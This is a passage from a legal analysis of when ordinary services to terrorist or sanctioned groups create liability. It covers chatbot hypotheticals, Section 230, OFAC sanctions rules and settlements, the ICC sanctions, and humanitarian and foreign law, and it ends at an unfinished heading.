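These questions are much easier when a company pays a terrorist group, as the French cement company Lafarge did. Lafarge kept a plant open in northern Syria during the civil war. In 2013 and 2014 it paid nearly $6 million, through intermediaries, to ISIS and the al-Nusra Front, another designated organisation. Some of the payments to ISIS rose with Lafarge's cement sales, and its managers asked ISIS to restrict competing cement.

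Lafarge pleaded guilty in a Brooklyn federal court in 2022 to conspiring to provide material support, and agreed to pay about $778 million. In April 2026 a French court convicted the company, its former chief executive and others of financing terrorism and violating sanctions. Fisch and colleagues note that investigations like these also help victims bring civil suits.

Lafarge was not protected from prosecution under § 2339B even though its motive was to sell cement, not to help ISIS kill people. In a civil suit, however, a judge who read *Ashley* as the judge in *Troell* did would still ask whether the company had meant to help with attacks. Because *Taamneh* limits what victims can recover but not what prosecutors can charge, a lawyer advising a company about terrorists among its customers cannot rely on it alone.

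### A repair guide from a chatbot

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he belongs to Hezbollah and asks how to fix his motorcycle. The chatbot tells him to clean the spark plug. A year later, Hezbollah kills an American with a rocket, and the victim's family sues the AI company.

They would almost certainly lose, because nothing connects the motorcycle to the rocket. The *Halberstam* factors, which courts use to judge whether help was substantial, also favour the company. It gave a small amount of help in a single conversation, was not present at the attack, and had no relationship with the man beyond the one it has with every user. Even if the company knew he was a member, that would show only that its help had reached someone in a terrorist organisation.

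Now suppose he rode the same motorcycle to the attack. The family could at least connect the advice to the killing. But unless the company knew he was planning violence, it would still have done no more than a garage that serves a customer who later commits a murder.

The outcome changes if the company knows more or does more, as these variations show. No court has ruled on these facts, so the last column is a judgement based on the cases above.

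| What happens | Link to an attack | Special treatment | Is the company likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member asks how to fix his own motorcycle | None | No | No |
| He says he needs it to carry a bomb to a market, an employee reads this, and the company lets the model go on helping | Direct | No | Yes, if the bombing follows and injures an American |
| The police warn the company about his account, but he still asks only about engines | Weak | No | Probably not, after *Ashley* |
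| Staff build a discounted repair assistant for the group's trucks | Depends on how the group uses them | Yes | Possibly, especially in Washington, D.C. |
| The company knowingly runs the group's supply planning for years | General, but the help is pervasive | Yes | Quite possibly, even without a link to one attack |

### Is an answer written for one user still a generic service?

A plaintiff would try to distinguish a chatbot from Twitter, which carried messages that ISIS had written. A chatbot writes something new in reply to one person, and this looks like active help. That matters because, as Pillard explained, someone who gives "affirmative assistance" can be liable with less guilty knowledge than someone who stands by in silence.

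The plaintiff would be right that the company is not passive, but an active service can still be routine. Standard Chartered issued letters of credit for the fertiliser companies, and each one must have been drawn up for a particular transaction, yet the court treated this as ordinary banking. Similarly, a tailor makes every suit to measure, but a gangster who buys one gets no special favour. If the chatbot would give a baker the same advice about his motorcycle, the member has received the standard service, even though nobody else received exactly those words.

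The drug companies' dealings were "bespoke" in a different sense, because the companies allegedly negotiated with people they knew to be militants and offered them bribes. An AI company would come closer to this if its staff switched off safety filters for a designated organisation's account or helped the organisation hide its identity.

The case is harder when the model adapts its answer to the group. Suppose the user explains that his unit must keep six trucks running on mountain roads with few spare parts, and the model produces a maintenance schedule. A logging company with six trucks could have got a similar schedule, so the service is still arguably routine. But the model has used what the user told it to make its help more useful to the unit. Twitter's algorithms also adapted to each user, and the Court did not object, but those algorithms only selected existing videos. A court might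 reasonably treat planning work for an armed unit differently.

How useful a model's answer is to a terrorist should matter less than one might expect. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court faulted a lower court for concentrating on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS. A company is not more culpable merely because its model gives better advice about engines.

### Does Section 230 protect the company?

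Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from most civil claims that treat them as the publisher of someone else's information. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit used it to dismiss claims by victims of Hamas attacks. The Supreme Court had planned to use *Gonzalez v. Google*, the companion case to *Taamneh*, to consider how far the protection extends. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the Court never reached the question because the claims failed for the same reasons as those against Twitter.

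An AI company would have trouble using Section 230 to defend a repair guide written by its model. The law does not protect content the company is responsible for creating or developing, even in part. When a user asks why his motorcycle will not start, the model composes the answer. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at the *Gonzalez* argument that the law would not protect such output. Two of its original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said they do not think it covers generative AI.

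The company could reply that its model learned about spark plugs from other people's writing, and that the user's request shaped the result. The first argument is weak, because human authors also learn from other people's books. The second is stronger for some tasks than for others. If the model quotes the manufacturer's manual word for word, the information comes from someone else. If it translates a letter, the user provides the meaning and the model provides the English words. But a plan for delivering flour may contain routes and quantities that nobody had worked out before.

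Even a complete victory on this point would help only in civil cases. Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so it could not stop a prosecution under § 2339B.

### Suits against AI companies

In May 2026, Fisch and colleagues singled out two new terrorism suits, both against older kinds of business. In one, victims of missile attacks in Iraq allege that British American Tobacco ran a cigarette venture with a North Korean state company and that the venture's profits paid for weapons. In the other, a shipping company is suing Iran and several Chinese banks over attacks by Yemen's Houthis. Their survey includes no AI company among the defendants, though it covers only the more notable cases. They expect the designation of drug cartels to expose more companies to such claims.

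People harmed by violence have sued AI companies on other grounds. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft for product liability and negligence. It alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions about her, that the product was badly designed, and that the companies had failed to warn people about its dangers.

In 2026 the family of a girl wounded in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knew enough about the danger to act. The company had banned the attacker's account months before the shooting but had not told the police. The suit relies on the kind of duty to act that nobody could identify in *Taamneh*. Such a duty has a precedent in California, where courts since the 1970s have required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient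 seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient, while a chatbot has millions of users, many of whom write about violence without meaning it, so it is difficult to say whether a company owes strangers the same care.

These claims depend on what the user revealed about his plans or state of mind. They do not require an American victim, a designated organisation or proof of aiding and abetting, so they can arise from a user with no connection to any group. A Hezbollah member's question about a motorcycle spark plug would give a plaintiff very little support for such a claim. Advice that fixes the motorcycle is not defective, and the company cannot tell from his membership alone whom to warn.

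## What do sanctions rules require of firms that serve the public?

OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, can fine an AI company for serving someone it was forbidden to serve, even if the company owes nothing to the victims of a terrorist attack. Victims have to connect the company to the attack, while OFAC only has to show that the company served the forbidden customer.

Executive Order 13224, the main counterterrorism order, bars Americans from contributing "funds, goods, or services to or for the benefit of" anyone on its list. Other sanctions orders use similar words. *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (2026), a joint guide by the American and British sanctions offices, OFAC and OFSI, says that blocking a person imposes an "across-the-board prohibition against transfers or dealings of any kind" in his property. Property includes contracts as well as trucks and bank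 accounts. A mechanic who repairs a blocked person's truck therefore breaks the rule in two ways, by working for him and by dealing with his property.

The words "for the benefit of" extend the ban to help given through someone else. A translator hired by a respectable law firm to translate a letter may violate the ban if the letter is for the firm's blocked client.

### Why harmless services count

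Congress banned material support because it believed that any help to a terrorist group contributes to its violence. Sanctions aim instead to change people's behaviour by shutting them out of American finance and commerce, as OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) explains. A trafficker who can't get his boiler fixed or his email hosted has one more reason to seek removal from the sanctions list. Because sanctions are meant to cause this inconvenience, a firm can't defend itself by saying that the service was harmless. This argument doesn't depend on fungibility, but it assumes that the person can get off the list by behaving better.

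The ban covers even the necessities of life unless an exception applies. OFAC's *General License No. 6* allows Americans to supply food, medicine and medical devices for the personal use of people blocked under a 2025 order against the International Criminal Court (ICC). It also covers software updates for those devices. Without that permission, an American company might have violated the sanctions by updating the software in a blocked judge's pacemaker. Section 2339B, by contrast, exempts medicine in the statute itself.

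### Liability without fault

In many cases OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a company that neither knew nor had reason to know that it was breaking the rules. Lawyers call this strict liability. A mechanic who thinks that Hezbollah's truck belongs to a bakery is innocent under § 2339B, but OFAC could still fine him for repairing it.

Strict liability largely avoids the question of whether a company "knows" what a user has told its chatbot. A company can face a civil sanctions penalty even if neither its staff nor the data on its servers could have revealed who the user was. Its knowledge mainly affects the size of the penalty. OFAC considers whether the violation was wilful or reckless, whether managers were aware of it, how much it harmed the aims of the sanctions, and whether the company had a compliance programme. OFAC may instead send a warning letter or take no action. If a company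 reports itself, OFAC may halve the base penalty.

In January 2025, the maximum civil penalty for each violation of the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. If OFAC counted ten replies to one blocked customer as ten violations, the maximum would be nearly $3.8 million. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

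These rules bind US citizens and permanent residents everywhere, anyone inside the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. Other foreigners must not cause an American to break the rules, and OFAC may add them to its sanctions list if they give "material support" to a blocked person. Material support in this sense carries no prison sentence, but OFAC can list someone for it without a trial.

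### Members, owned companies and whole countries

OFAC has listed Hezbollah and many of its financiers and commanders by name, but not every member. If the man with the broken motorcycle isn't on the list and the motorcycle is his own, a company that helps him has probably not served a blocked person. But if the company helps with the group's trucks, it is providing a service for Hezbollah's benefit, no matter who asked. This is close to the result that *Dhirane* suggests under § 2339B, except that the company's ignorance is not a defence under the sanctions rules.

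A company can be blocked without appearing on any list. Under the 50 per cent rule, an entity is blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. If one blocked man owns 30% of a haulage firm and another owns 25%, the firm is blocked because their combined stake is 55%. If the firm owns half of a garage, the garage is blocked too, even though the two men together hold only a 27.5% economic stake in it. But a firm whose only blocked owner holds 49% is not blocked under this rule, even if he makes every decision, because the rule is based on ownership, not control.

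Some sanctions apply to whole countries. OFAC gives Cuba and North Korea as examples of places with which Americans generally may not trade at all. Shaheen, Connor and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing Sanctions Compliance Risks* that American companies generally may not provide services to people who ordinarily live in embargoed places. The ban therefore covers a schoolteacher in Pyongyang who has never harmed anyone. However, many sanctions programmes named after a country restrict dealings only with listed people and companies.

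| Type of rule | Who is off limits | What a firm needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | A named person or group, anywhere in the world | Who the customer is |
| 50 per cent rule | An entity that blocked persons own by half or more | Who owns the customer |
| Country embargo | Almost everyone in a place | Where the customer lives |

A firm that runs an online service can usually make a reasonable guess about where its users are, but it knows much less about who they are and almost nothing about who owns the companies they work for.

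### Exemptions and licences

IEEPA, as amended, limits what the President may restrict through sanctions. Sanctions under that law may not restrict personal communications that transfer nothing of value, so an American can telephone a cousin whose assets are blocked. They also may not restrict imports or exports of "information or informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds, even commercial ones.

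Congress also exempted donations of food, clothing and medicine to relieve suffering, but allowed the President to override that exemption. President George W. Bush overrode it in Executive Order 13224, so a charity needs permission to give flour to a blocked group.

OFAC gives permission through licences, including general licences, which anyone who meets the conditions can use without applying. OFAC's *Selected General Licenses Issued* includes one from March 2025 for telecommunications, mail and some internet communications involving Ansarallah, the Yemeni movement also known as the Houthis. Another covers food, medicine and medical devices for the same movement, and an older one supports charities' work in Afghanistan. Some of these licences implement a wider United Nations exemption for humanitarian work.

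When the administration listed four ICC judges in June 2025, it issued general licences for legal services, for paying lawyers from money held abroad and for emergency medical care, according to OFAC's *Counter Narcotics Designations; International Criminal Court-related Designations*. Another licence gave Americans about a month, until 8 July, to wind up existing business with the judges. Any money they still owed the judges had to go into a blocked account in the United States.

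Where no general licence fits, a person can apply for a specific one. The applicant for OFAC's *License No. ICC-EO14203-2025-1405217-1*, for example, wrote to the agency through a Washington law firm in July 2025. The licence belongs to him alone, covers only the transactions it describes and expires in August 2027. A bank might apply for one over a large contract. A company almost certainly will not do so for a $20-a-month subscriber, and closing the account costs it very little.

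An OFAC licence lifts sanctions, but the offence in § 2339B has no exception for licence holders. The Houthis are both a designated organisation and a blocked one. Someone who provides them with email under the general licence has OFAC's permission, but § 2339B's own approval procedure does not cover that service. Prosecutors would find it embarrassing to charge a company for doing what the Treasury had publicly allowed, which probably protects the company more than anything in the statute does.

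### Is an AI answer a publication or a service?

If a chatbot's answer counts as informational material, IEEPA gives the President no power to stop a company from sending it to a blocked person. The statute protects information "regardless of format or medium of transmission", which sounds broad enough to include a chatbot's answer.

OFAC reads the exemption more narrowly. Its Iran regulations, for example, exempt only material that was "fully created and in existence" when the transaction took place. An American may sell a finished motorcycle manual to a customer in Tehran but may not write one for him. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted this reading and upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had supplied Iranian companies with software adapted to their needs.

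By that standard most AI answers are services, because the model composes them after the user asks. In a victim's lawsuit, a company can argue that it gives everyone the same kind of advice about spark plugs. But under OFAC's test, even routine advice can fall outside the exemption because it did not exist before the user asked for it.

The company still has some arguments in its favor. The court in *Amirnazmi* deferred to OFAC's interpretation, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies in that way. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because they would have interfered with the exchange of informational materials, even though TikTok was providing a service and its users had made the videos. The company could also point out that Congress expressly protected news feeds, which consist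 largely of stories not yet written when the customer subscribes.

OFAC has retreated on a similar question before. In 2003 it told an American engineering society that correcting the grammar of Iranian authors' papers was a forbidden service. Publishers protested and later sued, and by the end of 2004 OFAC had licensed ordinary editing. But it still treated editing as a service that needed its permission.

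OFAC's 2026 introduction does not discuss AI models, but an earlier licence covers a related service. In 2022 OFAC widened its licence for internet communication with Iran and listed "automated translation" among the services covered, along with chat and video calls. This suggests that OFAC thinks machine translation needs a licence and is willing to grant one when the users are ordinary people in an embargoed country. It is little evidence of how OFAC would treat a blocked terrorist group.

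Whether the exemption applies also depends on the type of request. It should apply if the motorcycle owner asks for the maker's manual and the model reproduces it word for word. A translation of the letter about the boiler is new text, though it adds little to what the author wrote. The flour plan, with its routes and lorry numbers, is consulting work, and the case for exempting it is the weakest of the three.

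### How firms check their customers

No general rule requires a company to screen its customers. A company must avoid dealing with sanctioned parties, but OFAC largely lets it decide how. Companies still have a strong reason to screen, because they can be held liable without fault and OFAC treats a serious compliance programme as a reason for leniency.

For example, when a customer signs up with a firm that sells translation online, the firm uses software to compare his name with OFAC's lists and also checks where he seems to be. Shaheen and colleagues advise companies to watch for internet addresses in sanctioned places and for patterns of virtual private network (VPN) use that suggest evasion, since VPNs hide a user's location. Other warning signs are identity details that don't match and requests to send payment to a third party.

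If the software finds a possible match, an employee has to decide whether it is real and may need to ask for a date of birth or a passport. If the match is false, the firm need do nothing more. If the customer is blocked, the firm must stop serving him and freeze whatever it holds for him. If he has $200 of unused credit, for example, the firm may not keep the money as its own or refund it, because a refund would transfer blocked property. Blocked funds go into a separate interest-bearing account in the United States, where they still belong to him but he can't use them.

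The firm then has ten business days to report the money to OFAC. Every year that it still holds the money on 30 June, it must report it again by 30 September. It must keep its records for ten years after the money is released.

If the customer isn't blocked but is writing from North Korea, there is normally nothing to freeze. The firm refuses the transaction and reports the refusal, again within ten business days. If a general licence or an exemption applies, the firm may go ahead, but it doesn't have to.

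Name-matching software would not flag a user who announces in the middle of a conversation that he works for Hezbollah, because his own name is not on the list and he may not have given it. But OFAC recommends that companies assess all the information available to them, which includes his statement. A sensible firm would ask whether he wants the service for himself or for the group, because the answer determines whether a blocked person is involved.

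### Four settlements

OFAC's settlements with technology firms involve ordinary services. In December 2025 Exodus Movement, an American company that makes software for storing cryptocurrency, agreed to pay about $3.1 million for 254 apparent violations of the Iran sanctions. Its support staff had answered questions from customers in Iran and in some cases suggested that they use a VPN. This is the closest case to a chatbot, because much of the service was written answers to users' questions. Liability is strict, so having a model write the answers would not have reduced Exodus's legal risk.

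Apple paid OFAC $466,912 in 2019 to settle a case over hosting and selling the apps of a Slovenian software company that OFAC had listed for its links to drug trafficking. OFAC objected to who the developer was, not to anything harmful in the apps. Microsoft paid OFAC nearly $3 million in 2023 to settle 1,339 apparent violations. It had provided software and related services, mostly through resellers, to blocked persons and to customers in Cuba, Iran, Syria and Crimea, often without knowing who the final customer was.

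The fourth company, Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, is a freight forwarder. Between September 2023 and February 2024 it helped import a machine from a supplier that OFAC had listed under its drug-trafficking sanctions. It agreed to pay $175,015, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Office* (2026). Only four of its ten apparent violations concerned the machine, and the other six concerned reporting rules. OFAC also complained that Pegasus took six months to answer a subpoena in full.

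These sums are trivial for Apple or Microsoft but would hurt a small company much more, and lawyers and staff time add to the cost. A firm that weighs those costs against the revenue from one suspicious customer will usually turn the customer away, even if the law would have allowed the firm to serve him.

### What happened to the judges

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. In February 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14203 in response to its investigations of Israelis and Americans. By December of that year his administration had put nine of the court's staff on the sanctions list, including six judges and the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The blocking rules that applied to them were much the same as those for listed terrorists, though nobody had accused them of terrorism.

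Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, was added to the sanctions list in August 2025 because she had voted to allow an investigation into crimes in Afghanistan. Amazon cancelled her account, she told The Irish Times in *‘It’s surreal’* (2025), and she came home to find that its voice assistant, Alexa, no longer responded. She lost her credit cards, regardless of which bank had issued them. A bank transfer she sent as a wedding present went missing for weeks, and booking a hotel or ordering an Uber became difficult. She told the Associated Press that an e-book she had bought had disappeared from her device.

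Khan lost his bank accounts and his court email address. The accounts were in Britain, and court staff said Microsoft had cancelled the address, according to an Associated Press article, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, circulated by De Martin (2025). Microsoft did not comment at the time but later denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court. That denial did not cover Khan, since Microsoft also acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected from its services. The staff's account and Microsoft's can both be true, because in 2025 Khan was a blocked person and the court was not.

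No court has ruled on these events, so the answers below are judgements, based on the rules, about how much of this the law required.

| What happened | Did US sanctions require it? |
|---|---|
| Amazon closed Prost's account | Almost certainly, unless a licence applied. Amazon is American and the account was a service to her. |
| Her cards stopped working | Largely. The main card networks are American, even when the bank is not. |
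| Her e-book disappeared | Probably not. A finished book is informational material. |
| Her wedding gift went missing | Only if the payment passed through the United States or an American bank. |
| Khan lost his British bank accounts | Not directly, if they held pounds and no American was involved. |
| Khan lost his court email | Probably, unless a licence applied. Microsoft's service to the court was also for his benefit. |

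The e-book is the clearest sign of caution, or perhaps of automation, since a company that closes an account may delete everything attached to it without anyone checking whether a book is exempt. The British accounts show a different kind of caution, because a foreign bank that keeps a blocked customer could lose its access to dollars, and OFAC could list it for supporting him. Prost said that some enforcement outside the United States was discretionary, and the Associated Press described companies' responses as unpredictable.

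On 9 October 2026 the administration listed the International Criminal Court itself. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) quoted Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, on "crippling its ability to operate". On the same day, OFAC issued four general licences that limit the sanctions' effect. One lets Americans maintain or wind up their dealings with the court until 7 April 2027. Another authorises telecommunications, cloud services and support for business software, according to Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). For those services at least, *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026) overstates the sanctions' effect when it reports that they cut the court off from technology companies. The second licence covers an AI model that translates witness statements only if the model counts as a cloud service or business software, and a cautious provider might refuse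 to supply one before that is settled.

### Can the ban cover speech?

Sanctions conflict with the First Amendment when the forbidden service is speech. The leading case is *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury*, in which the federal appeals court in California issued its final opinion in 2012. OFAC had blocked an Islamic charity in Oregon over its alleged support for terrorism. A local group, the Multicultural Association of Southern Oregon, wanted to hold press conferences and demonstrations with the charity but feared that this would count as a forbidden service.

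The judges held that the First Amendment protected this joint advocacy, even though the Supreme Court had ruled only two years earlier, in *Humanitarian Law Project*, that Congress could ban coordinated speech for the PKK. They noted that the Oregon charity was an American organisation, and that the Court had expressly declined to approve such a ban for domestic groups. They also saw little evidence that press conferences in Oregon would help the charity's parent organisation abroad to support terrorism. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends heavily on where a group is based, and a press conference can make a group look respectable wherever its office is.

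The court also found that OFAC had given the charity too little explanation and should have obtained a warrant before freezing its property, but it left the charity on the list. The ruling protects advocacy, not services in general, so it would not have allowed the Multicultural Association to fix the charity's van.

The ICC sanctions have led to several similar rulings. Matthew Smith, who gathers evidence of crimes in Myanmar, and Akila Radhakrishnan, a human rights lawyer who works on Afghanistan, sued because the sanctions order stopped them from giving evidence and legal advice to the court's prosecutors. A federal judge in Maine granted them an injunction in July 2025 and refused to dismiss their case in September 2026, finding a "strong likelihood" that the order violated their rights. That ruling was not final, according to ACLU's *Court Denies Trump Administration’s Bid to Dismiss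 Case Challenging ICC Sanctions* (2026). The judge also thought the order was "incompatible" with IEEPA on the advocates' reasonable reading.

Two law professors won a similar case in New York. Judge Jesse Furman relied on that decision on 13 October 2026 when he temporarily barred the government from punishing two American human rights organisations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*. He refused to declare the whole order unconstitutional.

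In November, a federal judge permanently barred the administration from penalising groups for working with the International Criminal Court (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC*). Earlier decisions had protected only the people who sued, but this one extended First Amendment protection to all Americans, according to *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory* (Hurowitz, 2026).

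These trial judges' rulings do not make it safe to give legal advice to every blocked person. The Supreme Court allowed Congress to ban very similar advice to the PKK, and trial judges could not overrule it. The cases differ in who received the help. The government can say that lessons in international law may help a violent group to survive, but it would struggle more to explain how evidence about massacres in Myanmar endangers Americans. A company that answers questions for Hezbollah would have to argue against the PKK ruling, with far less sympathy from the judge.

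The rulings also protect Americans' speech, so they don't directly help blocked people buy things. Amazon has no obvious First Amendment right to run a voice assistant for Prost, and she gains nothing directly from a ruling about Smith's evidence. Three of the court's judges have themselves sued to overturn their listings and the order behind them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Their suit was still pending when the administration listed the whole court in October 2026.

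## Where do humanitarian rules and other countries draw the line?

US law bans nearly all help to a designated organisation, with a few exceptions. By contrast, humanitarian law (also called the law of armed conflict) makes some help a duty. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require each side in a war, including a civil war, to collect and care for the wounded and sick. Doctors may treat one patient before another only for medical reasons, so a wounded insurgent has the same claim to a surgeon as a wounded soldier.

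Humanitarian law also protects the people who provide this care. Two protocols of 1977 forbid punishing anyone for medical work that follows medical ethics, whoever the patient is. The United States has ratified neither, but in 2022 it voted for a Security Council resolution whose preamble notes "the non-punishment of any person for carrying out medical activities" (text in Konstandakis, *UN Security Council, Resolution 2664 on Humanitarian Exemptions to UN Sanctions Regime*). The protocols protect a surgeon who removes a bullet from a PKK fighter. Section 2339B, as the court read it in *Farhane*, exempts the drugs she gives him but not her work.

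Medical neutrality applies only in armed conflicts and only to medical work, so it does not protect a mechanic or a translator.

Humanitarian law also encourages some of the teaching that the Supreme Court allowed Congress to ban. The second 1977 protocol calls for its rules to reach as many people as possible, and the Geneva Conventions let impartial bodies such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offer their services to any side in a civil war. In its teaching case on *Humanitarian Law Project*, the ICRC asks students whether the decision could make its work with armed groups criminal. Under the statute's wording, that work could be criminal, because an American delegate who teaches PKK commanders not to shoot prisoners is passing on a specific skill. Still, it is hard to imagine a prosecutor charging her.

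### The Security Council's exemption

Relief agencies that deliver food face a similar problem. When the UN Security Council freezes an armed group's assets, states must stop money and goods from reaching the group, so an agency that pays a fee at a port the group controls may violate the freeze. In December 2022 the Council adopted Resolution 2664, a standing exemption for humanitarian aid, by 14 votes to none, with India abstaining (United Nations, 2022). The resolution binds all 193 member states, according to Lawfare's *The U.N. Security Council Adopts a Standing Humanitarian "Carve-Out"*.

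The resolution permits the money, goods and services needed to deliver humanitarian aid on time or to support basic human needs. But it covers only certain providers:

- the United Nations and other international organisations
- humanitarian organisations with observer status at the UN General Assembly, such as the ICRC
- publicly funded charities that take part in UN aid plans
- the employees, grantees, subsidiaries and implementing partners of all these bodies, while they act in that role

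A planner who works out how to deliver twenty tonnes of flour is therefore covered if he works for the World Food Programme, but not if he draws up the same plan as a private volunteer.

The resolution asks but does not require aid providers to use "reasonable efforts" to minimise any benefit to sanctioned groups. The Council thus accepts that some aid will reach fighters, whereas Congress found that any contribution to a terrorist group facilitates its crimes.

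The International Peace Institute (2024) points out other limits to the exemption. It covers asset freezes but not arms embargoes or travel bans, and it does not change sanctions or criminal laws that a country has adopted on its own. The exemption's preamble also recalls a 2019 resolution that requires states to criminalise the wilful funding of terrorist organisations "for any purpose", even without a link to a particular attack. The 2019 resolution urges states to consider the effect on humanitarian work but doesn't oblige them to exempt it.

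At first the exemption covered the sanctions on ISIS and al-Qa'ida for only two years. The Council voted unanimously in December 2024 to keep it (United Nations, 2024), and the American representative called it a "landmark carveout" (*S/PV.9802*, 2024). The United States and Ireland had led the original negotiations. The United States applies the exemption to its own sanctions through OFAC licences, but Congress has not added one to § 2339B, the criminal statute on material support.

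### Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 forbids particular kinds of help to a proscribed (banned) organisation. The Act makes it a crime to invite support for such a group or to help arrange a meeting that supports it. It also forbids providing money or other property while knowing, or having reasonable cause to suspect, that it may be used for terrorism. This includes paying for the group's clinic, because the Act counts anything done for the benefit of a proscribed organisation as done for terrorism.

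But the Act has no general offence of providing a service. A mechanic who fits a new engine in a proscribed group's truck has supplied property, while one who only adjusts the old engine has probably not committed any of these offences. This distinction is a little arbitrary, since both repairs get the truck moving, but it leaves more room than § 2339B for translation and advice. The later Terrorism Act 2006 could still apply to the second mechanic if he intended to help someone commit an act of terrorism.

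British law requires less knowledge on the helper's part than American law does. Sally Lane and John Letts sent money to their son Jack, who had gone to ISIS territory in Syria. In *R v Lane* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that they could be guilty even if they did not suspect that the money might be used for terrorism, as long as they had information that would have made a reasonable person suspect it. A jury convicted them in 2019 for sending £223, and the judge gave them 15-month suspended sentences.

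Canada separates goods from other help in a different way, by what the helper must know or intend. Its Criminal Code makes it a crime to provide property or financial services knowing that they will benefit a terrorist group. For other contributions, including a skill, prosecutors must prove that the helper meant to make the group better able to carry out terrorist activity. In *R v Khawaja* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada explained that ordinary social and professional contact with terrorists is not a crime without that purpose, and that conduct posing only a negligible risk of harm falls outside the offence. A Canadian mechanic who repairs a group's truck just to earn his fee therefore has a defence that an American mechanic lacks.

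The rule on property caused trouble after the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, because Canadian charities could hardly work there without paying taxes to the new rulers. Parliament amended the Code in 2023 so that the offence no longer covers people whose sole purpose is humanitarian assistance, such as handing out flour, under an impartial humanitarian organisation. They must follow international law and make reasonable efforts to limit any benefit to terrorists. Others may need to apply for a government permit to provide health care, schooling, help with earning a living and similar services.

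Australia has separate offences for supporting a terrorist organisation and for associating with its members. Support is a crime only if it would help the organisation engage in terrorism, which is close to how two judges read the word "material" in *Ozurumba*. The maximum sentence for support is 25 years if the helper knows that the group is a terrorist organisation, and 15 if he is reckless about whether it is one.

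The association offence carries up to three years in prison. It applies to someone who meets or communicates with a member at least twice, supports the organisation by doing so, and intends that support to help it expand or survive. Parliament made exceptions for public worship, purely humanitarian aid, legal representation, and close relatives dealing with family matters. A sister who helps a member write to his landlord about the boiler would almost certainly be safe, because she doesn't intend to help the organisation expand or survive and because this is a family matter.

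### When ordinary work becomes a crime in Germany

The European Union leaves more to its member states. Its 2017 terrorism directive requires them to punish people who give resources to a terrorist group knowing that this will contribute to the group's crimes. Recital 38, in the directive's introduction, states that the directive does not cover humanitarian work by impartial organisations that international law recognises. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no right by itself. The EU's 2024 directive on sanctions offences gives aid workers firmer protection because it puts a similar exemption in a binding article.

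German courts have gone further and worked out when ordinary work makes someone an accomplice. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, calls such work "neutral" acts. The BGH (2024) summarised its rules when it considered the case of a typist at the Nazi concentration camp of Stutthof:

- If the offender's activity aims only at crime and the helper knows this, any help makes him an accomplice, however ordinary it is.
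- If the activity also has lawful parts and the help is confined to them, he is not an accomplice.
- If he merely thinks that a crime is possible, he can usually rely on the everyday nature of his work. He loses that protection if the risk he recognised was so high that he was in effect promoting the plans of someone obviously inclined to crime.

The court upheld the typist's conviction for aiding 10,505 murders and five attempted murders because she knew that the men she worked for ran the camp for wholly criminal ends. It did so even though typing letters is ordinary office work and she may have typed some orders for harmless goods.

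Freie Universität Berlin introduces law students to the problem of everyday help for wrongdoers with the example of a man who buys a bread roll to hide poison in. A baker who sells him the roll knowing the plan is an accomplice, because the purchase has no purpose except murder. But if the roll is for lunch, and the baker knows only that his customer once killed a man, the baker has done nothing wrong.

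A mechanic's position can be more complicated. Suppose a customer runs a delivery firm that carries furniture by day and smuggles cigarettes at night, and asks the mechanic to work on his van.

| What the mechanic knows and does | Is he an accomplice to the smuggling? |
|---|---|
| He has heard rumours and replaces the brakes | Almost certainly not. He only thinks a crime is possible. |
| He knows about the smuggling and replaces the brakes | Probably not. The firm needs brakes for its furniture deliveries too. |
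| He knows, and builds a hidden compartment for cigarettes | Yes. The compartment makes sense only as part of the crime. |
| He knows that the firm has stopped moving furniture, and replaces the brakes | Yes. The van now serves only the smuggling. |

The second row depends on a disagreement within the BGH. Its Fourth Senate (BGH, 2025) ruled on a builder whose subcontractor failed to pay social insurance for his workers. It held that hiring the subcontractor, renting rooms to those workers and recommending a tax adviser were not criminal help. All three would have been useful to an honest business. The builder was still guilty because he had also helped the subcontractor hide the fraud behind a series of companies.

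Eight months later another panel, the First Senate, rejected that test in a similar case. The defendant had found lodgings and vehicles for illegally employed workers, and had also intimidated people on the employers' behalf. The BGH (2026) reasoned that many kinds of help have both lawful and criminal uses, and that judging each act in isolation ignores its context. It noted that a lawyer's letters to the tax office and a machine for making cigarettes are also useful apart from any crime, but that this had not decided earlier cases about them.

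The First Senate is right that a van can serve both purposes at once. But a mechanic needs to know before he starts work whether he may do it, and the Fourth Senate's test is easier to apply at that point. The two senates might well agree about a garage that charges everyone the same price and has no share in the smuggling.

### Money for a daughter in Syria

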